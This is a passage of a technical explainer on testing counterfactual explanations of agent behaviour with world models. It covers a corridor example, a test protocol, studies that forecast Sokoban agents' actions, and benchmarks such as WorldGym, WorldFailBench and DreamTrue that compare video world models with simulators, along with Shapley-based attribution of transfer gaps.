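The intervention is to remove the box and run the corridor many times. The robot still stops in 20% of runs, because it spends two of the ten seconds in front of the door with or without the box.

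In a counterfactual about this run, the person still steps out at second 6. Without the box, the robot would already have passed the door by then and would not have stopped. So the box caused this stop, although it has no effect on how often the robot stops.

In a simulator, one can answer the third question by restoring the starting state and reusing the same random numbers. But if removing the box makes the program draw one fewer random number, every later draw shifts, and the person steps out at a different time.

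### Why recordings cannot answer the third question

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer such questions on its own, however accurate it is and however much data it has. In the corridor, for example, suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, a person who steps out at second *t* with the box present would also step out at second *t* without it. In the second, that person would step out at second 10 − *t* without the box. In both worlds, the moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ten seconds, with or without the box, so recordings from the two look the same. Yet if the box had been absent in the run with *t* = 6, the robot would have passed undisturbed in the first world and stopped in the second, where the person would have appeared at second 4.

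No recording contains the same run both with and without the box, so the recordings can't distinguish the two worlds. Common sense favors the first, but it relies on what we know about people and boxes, not on the recordings. A generative model that turns random noise into outcomes has the same problem. Relabeling its noise separately for each action leaves all its predictions unchanged but changes which outcomes of different actions belong to the same event.

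The proposed remedy starts from the observed outcome and adds the difference that the world model predicts between two actions:

outcome under the other action = observed outcome + *f*(state, other action) − *f*(state, action taken)

Fröhlich's correction for recorded trajectories has the same form. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 meters with the chosen command and 14 with another, but the boat travels only 8. Subtracting the 2-meter shortfall from the other prediction gives an estimate of 12 meters. This is correct if a hidden current caused the shortfall and would push equally hard in both cases. If the boat fell short because a worn motor delivered only 80% of the command, the true answer is 11.2 meters.

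The method therefore assumes that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. Under this assumption and some smoothness conditions, halving the duration of a step cuts the unexplained share of the disturbance's effect to about a quarter of its previous size. In four simulated systems, the method explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, while the same world models without the observed outcome explained 38% to 46%. Even an exact simulator that wasn't given the disturbance explained only about half. When a fault scaled the command, as in the worn motor, the version of the method that did best in the other tests did worse than always guessing the average. The method can also fail at contacts, and it covers only one step, so it couldn't explain the robot's stop in the corridor.

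*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) describes two other approaches. One trains on pairs of runs that share the same randomness, which usually requires a simulator. The other recovers the noise that would have led a diffusion world model to produce an observed frame, then reuses that noise with a different action. In a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, reusing the noise kept the obstacles closer to those in the original frame than an ordinary prediction did, with a pixel error of 2.34 instead of 9.57.

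Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment. Each of these models gives the correct policy gradient on average, so this ambiguity doesn't bias their policy training. But it is a serious problem for an explanation, because the box can cause the stop in one model and not in another.

### A test protocol

Suppose a closed-loop gradient suggests that a crate at step 40 made a robot brake at step 60. An analyst could test this as follows:

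1. **State the prediction first.** Write down what to change, when, by how much, and what the agent should then do. Here, the robot should not brake at step 60 if the crate is gone at step 40.
2. **Make the change in the world model.** Remove the simulated crate and rerun the policy. If the robot still brakes, the gradient was a poor guide to a change of this size.
3. **Make the same change in the real environment.** Restore a state from before the robot saw the crate, remove it, and let the policy act. Also rerun the episode without any change, to confirm that the robot brakes again.
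4. **Add a control.** Remove an object of similar size with a low attribution. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, use this kind of control for robot policies. They mask the image regions that their attribution ranks highest, and compare the result with masking equally large random regions.
5. **Separate the paths.** Remove the crate again, but make the robot repeat its recorded actions until step 59, then see what the policy chooses. This blocks the effects that run through its earlier actions. In the worked example of the self-correcting agent, it would give −1.44 instead of −0.49.
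6. **Repeat the test.** Choose the episodes in advance and report every result. If 8 of 10 predictions come true, the actual rate could still be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

Because steps 2 and 3 use the same policy, any reliable difference between their results must come from the world model or from a mismatch between the two edits.

| Action changes in the world model | Action changes in the real environment | Likely conclusion |
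|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The crate influenced the agent |
| Yes | No | The influence exists only in the model |
| No | Yes | The model lacks a real influence |
| No | No | The crate had no influence, or something else took its place |

The analyst can distinguish the two possibilities in the last row by removing the crate together with other objects that might have the same effect. The direction swaps in the CoinRun agent's memory would complement this protocol, since they change the agent rather than its environment.

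### When the real environment cannot be edited

An environment can sometimes be edited without its source code. The source code of Atari games is not public, but in the work behind the Pong result, researchers changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory. One such change to Pong freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball flies toward the agent.

If an analyst can't change the environment's state, they can edit what the agent sees. Atrey and colleagues note that pixel edits could have produced their Breakout changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) takes this approach with models that answer questions about images. It changes the visual detail that the model's explanation cites, such as the shape of a stop sign, and verifies that the rest of the picture stayed the same. Editing a single frame tests only an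 agent's immediate response. An analyst who pastes a crate into the robot's view would have to keep redrawing it as the robot moves, and would still miss any collision because the crate can't block the robot.

Recordings can sometimes rule out an explanation, because a causal link is unlikely if the supposed cause and effect don't vary together. Even then, a cause may act through two paths whose effects cancel out. Confirming an explanation from recordings is much harder. In another of Déletang's grid worlds, a pill lay on the left whenever the floor was sand and on the right whenever it was grass. One agent reached the pill in about 99% of runs, but when the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, the agent succeeded only about half the time. It had learned to follow the floor, which no recording from the original maze could have shown.

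A last resort is to reason from similar agents. Déletang and colleagues considered an unknown agent that had been seen only once, taking a red pill in a room where it could also have taken a green one. They asked whether it would have taken the red pill if the door to a second, identical room had been open instead. They trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, assumed that the unknown agent was one of these two types, and calculated a 99.2% probability that it would have taken the red pill. Nobody can check this figure without running the unknown agent, and the figure would be wrong for an agent that takes whichever pill is closer.

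## Robot policies run inside video world models

A closed-loop gradient explains what an agent did in a world-model rollout. If the agent would have behaved differently in the real environment, the gradient doesn't explain its real behavior, however accurate the derivatives are. To check for this, one can run the policy from the same starting point in both and compare its behavior, without computing any gradients.

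### Forecasting an agent's next five actions

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how well a world model reveals what an agent will do next. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. They trained four agents and recorded part of each agent's internal computation, its inner state:

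| Agent | How it chooses actions | Inner state |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in its own world model, using a hand-written search method | The future that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to plan with a world model | All the futures it imagined |
| DRC | Has no world model, but plays better with more time to compute | Its memory |
| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | Its last image-processing layer |

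A separate network, the predictor, then forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. The predictor also forecast whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. It always received the current state and action, and in some tests the agent's inner state as well. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers also ran the policy for five steps in a learned copy of Sokoban and gave the predictor the rollout.

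MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of the action forecasts from 40% to 87%. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved forecasts of actions but not of the blue tile, probably because the tile doesn't affect the reward and the agents ignored it. Simulating DRC and IMPALA in an accurate world model gave better forecasts than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did.

Chung and colleagues then made the world model inaccurate in three ways:

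| Setting | Change | Example of a bad prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | The world model's recurrent part had a quarter as many channels | A box went through a wall, and the blue tile vanished |
| Ignored actions | The game ignored a quarter of the agent's actions at random | The character gradually faded |
| Uncertain position | The game drew the character up to one step from its true position | The character disappeared |

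The action forecasts generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulation. Chung and colleagues point out that a plan can be informative even if its predicted images are wrong, because MuZero's search depends mainly on predicted rewards and values. A simulated policy, however, has to act on the predicted images. If the character is missing from them, the policy receives an input unlike anything in its training, and its response may have little to do with how it plays the actual game. For the blue tile, neither approach was consistently better.

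The comparison is limited because the researchers tested the two approaches on different agents and trained only one agent of each type for each degraded setting. Only the small-model setting isolates the effect of a bad world model. When the game ignores a quarter of all actions, even a perfect world model couldn't predict which ones, and at least one of any five consecutive actions is ignored 76% of the time. The predictor also trained on up to 50,000 real steps, so it may have learned to correct the world model's regular mistakes. An explanation computed directly from a rollout would not have that correction.

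### Successes that exist only in the video

Sokoban has simple pictures and few rules, whereas a world model for robots has to generate video of arms, cloth and bottles. Researchers hope to use such models to test policies without a physical robot. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), later published as WorldGym, Quevedo, Liang and Yang trained a single video model on recordings of several robots and of the LIBERO simulator. They ran OpenVLA, an earlier version of the robot policy that Kim and Park tested, in both LIBERO and the video model. The language model GPT-4o watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had completed the task.

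The world model's training data included OpenVLA's own runs, so the researchers added random noise to the policy to produce actions unlike those in the data.

| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
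| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underestimated the success rate of the familiar policy and overestimated those of the unfamiliar ones. Quevedo and colleagues emphasize that it still ranked the four groups of tasks and the three noise levels correctly. But the ranking fails between OpenVLA and its noisy versions. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA succeeded in about 67% of runs in LIBERO and 42% in the world model. With the least noise, it succeeded in 9% of runs in LIBERO and 50% in the world model. The policy that almost always fails in LIBERO therefore scored slightly higher in the world model than the one that usually succeeds. That 8-point difference could be chance, but the world model did not reproduce the difference of more than 50 points in LIBERO.

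Errors by GPT-4o probably don't explain the invented successes. It almost never mistook a failure for a success in videos from LIBERO itself, though generated videos may be harder to judge. The world model reproduced arm movements well but made mistakes with objects. In one video an orange vanishes, and in another an object turns into something else. Quevedo and colleagues suspect this happens because too few training frames show the robot handling objects. As with the smoothed contacts discussed earlier, the model is least reliable where the robot touches something.

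Suppose an analyst uses a saliency map to find out why the noisy policy picked up a bowl in one of these videos. The map would highlight something, perhaps the bowl's rim, even if the real arm would have missed the bowl.

### Failing for a different reason

A world model can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a cloth into a basket. In the real run it grasps the cloth but drops it, while in the world model it tries to grasp the basket. Both runs fail, so a comparison of success rates would count them as agreeing. But an analyst who studied only the simulated run would try to explain why the policy chose the wrong object, when its actual problem is that it drops the cloth. In another example, moving the basket makes the real success rate fall sharply, but the world model still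 predicts a high one.

To measure such errors, they ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, 50 times per task. They then ran the same policies from the same starting images in seven world models. Each policy acted on the generated images, so an early error could change its later actions. Experts marked the stage of the task at which each failure occurred and labeled it as a planning failure, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as missing a grasp. The researchers also repeated all the simulator runs once to see how much the results vary by chance.

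The table shows how well each world model reproduced differences between the five policies, first in their success rates and then in how often they failed at each stage. A correlation of 1 is perfect. The last column is the average error, in percentage points, in how often a policy has each type of failure.

| Compared with the first simulator runs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure types |
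|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator runs | 0.94 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | −0.05 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | −0.12 | 22.4 |

DW05 was by far the best at comparing success rates, but the policy failures it produced showed almost nothing about where different policies fail in the simulator. Chance can't explain this, because a second set of simulator runs reproduced the stages at which policies failed almost perfectly. In a task where the robot sorts blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so someone who relied on it would try to improve placing instead of grasping.

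Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. They shifted, rotated or resized one object in steps, and selected 60 pairs of neighboring settings where the success rate in RoboTwin changed by at least 30 points. They remeasured the success rates with new random seeds so that the selection wouldn't exaggerate the changes. In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small.

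Zhang and colleagues conclude that world models make policies seem less sensitive to such changes than they are, but the evidence also fits world models that reproduce the sharp changes at the wrong settings. They chose pairs of settings between which the simulator's success rate changes sharply, and ran the world models only at those two settings. If a world model had an equally sharp drop between −80° and −100°, it would show no change between −60° and −80° and seem insensitive. Running it at many angles would show whether its success rate declines too gradually or drops at the wrong angle. For the bottle, either error would spoil an explanation of why the policy fails at −80°.

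The labels also describe only visible behavior, as Zhang and colleagues note. A world model might reproduce every type and stage of failure for reasons unrelated to why the real policy fails.

### Training on movements that miss

Robot recordings contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a video model may learn that objects rise whenever a gripper does. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct this without recording new failures. They shift the end point of a recorded arm movement so that the gripper may miss the object, and have the world model generate the video. No real video of the altered movement exists for comparison, but some errors are still obvious, such as a cup that rises although the gripper missed it. The researchers had people mark such defects in about 45,000 videos, trained a second network to recognize them, and used its scores to train the world model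 further.

On 160 altered movements, human raters found implausible interactions between robot and objects in 48% of videos before this training and 6% after it. But the second network takes only the video as input, so it rewards videos that look plausible. A video in which the gripper convincingly misses the cup would score well even if the real gripper would have caught it.

The researchers then compared the finished model with Ctrl-World on 240 runs by four policies in RoboTwin, of which 96 had succeeded and 144 had failed:

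| Result | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate, in points | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Average overestimate of success rate, in points | 5.42 | 0.42 |

The error fell mainly because DreamTrue generated fewer false successes. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from training on altered movements, because the two models also differ in other ways and the researchers didn't include a version of DreamTrue without that training in this test.

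The test was also easier than the one in WorldFailBench. The world models received the complete sequence of actions the policy had taken in the simulator, so the policy never saw a generated image. In a closed loop, where the policy reacts to generated images, a cup drawn slightly too far to the left could make the policy reach left, and the errors could grow. An explanation that follows the policy's reactions needs the closed loop, so its error rate could be considerably higher.

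### Why correlated success rates don't validate an explanation

Researchers often judge a world model by whether it ranks policies correctly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, for example, treat the correlation between real and predicted success rates as the central measure. This is reasonable for choosing the best of several policies, but it allows many errors in individual runs. Suppose three policies have these success rates, and whether a run succeeds in the world model is unrelated to whether the same run succeeds in reality:

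| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in the world model | Runs with the same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 62% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 70% | 62% |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the world model predicts the wrong outcome in 42% of runs, and for policy B its predictions are no better than chance.

Something similar happens on a smaller scale with DreamTrue. Its average overestimate is only 0.42 points because the 12 invented successes and the 11 missed ones nearly cancel. An analyst who picked one of the 240 runs at random would still have a 10% chance of explaining an outcome that didn't occur. WorldFailBench shows that even a correctly predicted outcome can come from the wrong events.

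GigaWorld-1 includes a human rating that partly separates getting the outcome right from getting the events leading to it right. A rollout gets 3 points if both are right, 2 if the outcome is right but the events are flawed, 1 if the outcome is wrong but the video is stable, and 0 if the outcome is wrong and the video falls apart. This order makes sense for evaluating policies, but for explanations a rollout with 2 points may be more dangerous than one with 1, because an analyst who sees a wrong outcome at least knows that something went wrong. Realistic images are not much reassurance either, since the researchers concluded from 324,000 short rollout segments that following the robot's actions faithfully over long periods matters more than visual realism.

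To explain a single decision, an analyst therefore needs evidence about that decision. At a minimum, the analyst should start the real robot from the same situation and check whether it makes the same choice at the same point. If it does, the test protocol described earlier can show whether the proposed cause is also real. If it doesn't, the analyst should find out which of the world model's errors led the policy to act differently.

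### Which of the model's errors mattered?

In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li and colleagues apply attribution to the world model itself. They start from a policy that did well in the world model but worse in a particular real run, and define the transfer gap as

gap = total reward in the real run − average total reward in the world model

In the Pong game with blackouts described at the start, the gap is 15 − 21 = −6. To divide it among the time steps, they rerun the game with a mixture of the two worlds. For a set *Z* of time steps, the world model determines what happens at the steps in *Z*, and the real environment determines what happens at all the others:

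*f*(*Z*) = total reward in the real run − total reward in the mixed run

Each step then receives a Shapley value, as each input did in Kim and Park's study. A step's value is the average change in *f* when that step switches to the world model. A mixed run reuses the recorded events as long as it matches the recorded run, so that differences in the final score don't come from new random draws.

A run of *T* steps has 2 to the power *T* possible mixtures, far too many to try. The method therefore searches from coarse to fine:

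1. Divide the run into two halves and calculate one Shapley value for each half.
2. Discard a half if its value per step is close to zero.
3. Divide what remains in two again, and continue until each block is a single step.

The Pong run has about 1,800 steps, so the search takes 11 rounds. A comparison of the images would flag all fifteen blackouts, but the search attributed the whole loss in score to the ones at steps 536 and 1311. Removing those two blackouts restored the agent's full score, because it had recovered from the other thirteen within a few paddle movements.

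In shorter and longer versions of the test, the search needed from 28 reruns for 100 steps to 156 for 3,000. Estimating all the Shapley values at once took 750 reruns on average for 100 steps and never succeeded within 5,000 reruns for 1,000 steps or more. Li and colleagues also tested an agent in CoinRun, where a sudden wind sometimes cut its jumps short. In a run of 1,000 steps, only two of about ten shortened jumps affected the reward.

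The search can miss errors that cancel out. If one error lowers the agent's score by three points and another in the same half raises it by three, replacing the entire half leaves the score unchanged, and the search discards both errors. Li and colleagues suggest a second search that uses the absolute value of the change in score, but this wouldn't help here because the change is still zero. Repeating the search with different dividing points could put the two errors in separate blocks.

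Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a learned world model. These experiments used the ordinary game as the world model and a modified game as the real environment, and the two differed in only a few clear-cut ways. A video model is slightly wrong in every frame, and the number of reruns grows exponentially with the number of errors that matter. Each round could require about 1,000 reruns with 10 such errors, and about a billion with 30.

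The mixed runs also require the real environment to continue from a state that the world model predicted. A game can load such a state if the prediction includes the position of every object, but researchers can't reset a real kitchen to the state shown in a generated image. For physical robots, the method would therefore need a conventional simulator in place of the real environment.

Where such a simulator exists, the same search could examine a single decision. The analyst would replace the total reward with a number that is 1 if the agent brakes at step 60 and 0 otherwise. The search would then find the prediction errors that made the agent brake in the world model but not in the simulator. If it found only one such error, at step 45, correcting that step should keep the agent from braking at step 60, as in the simulator. The analyst could then recompute the closed-loop gradient along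 the corrected run.
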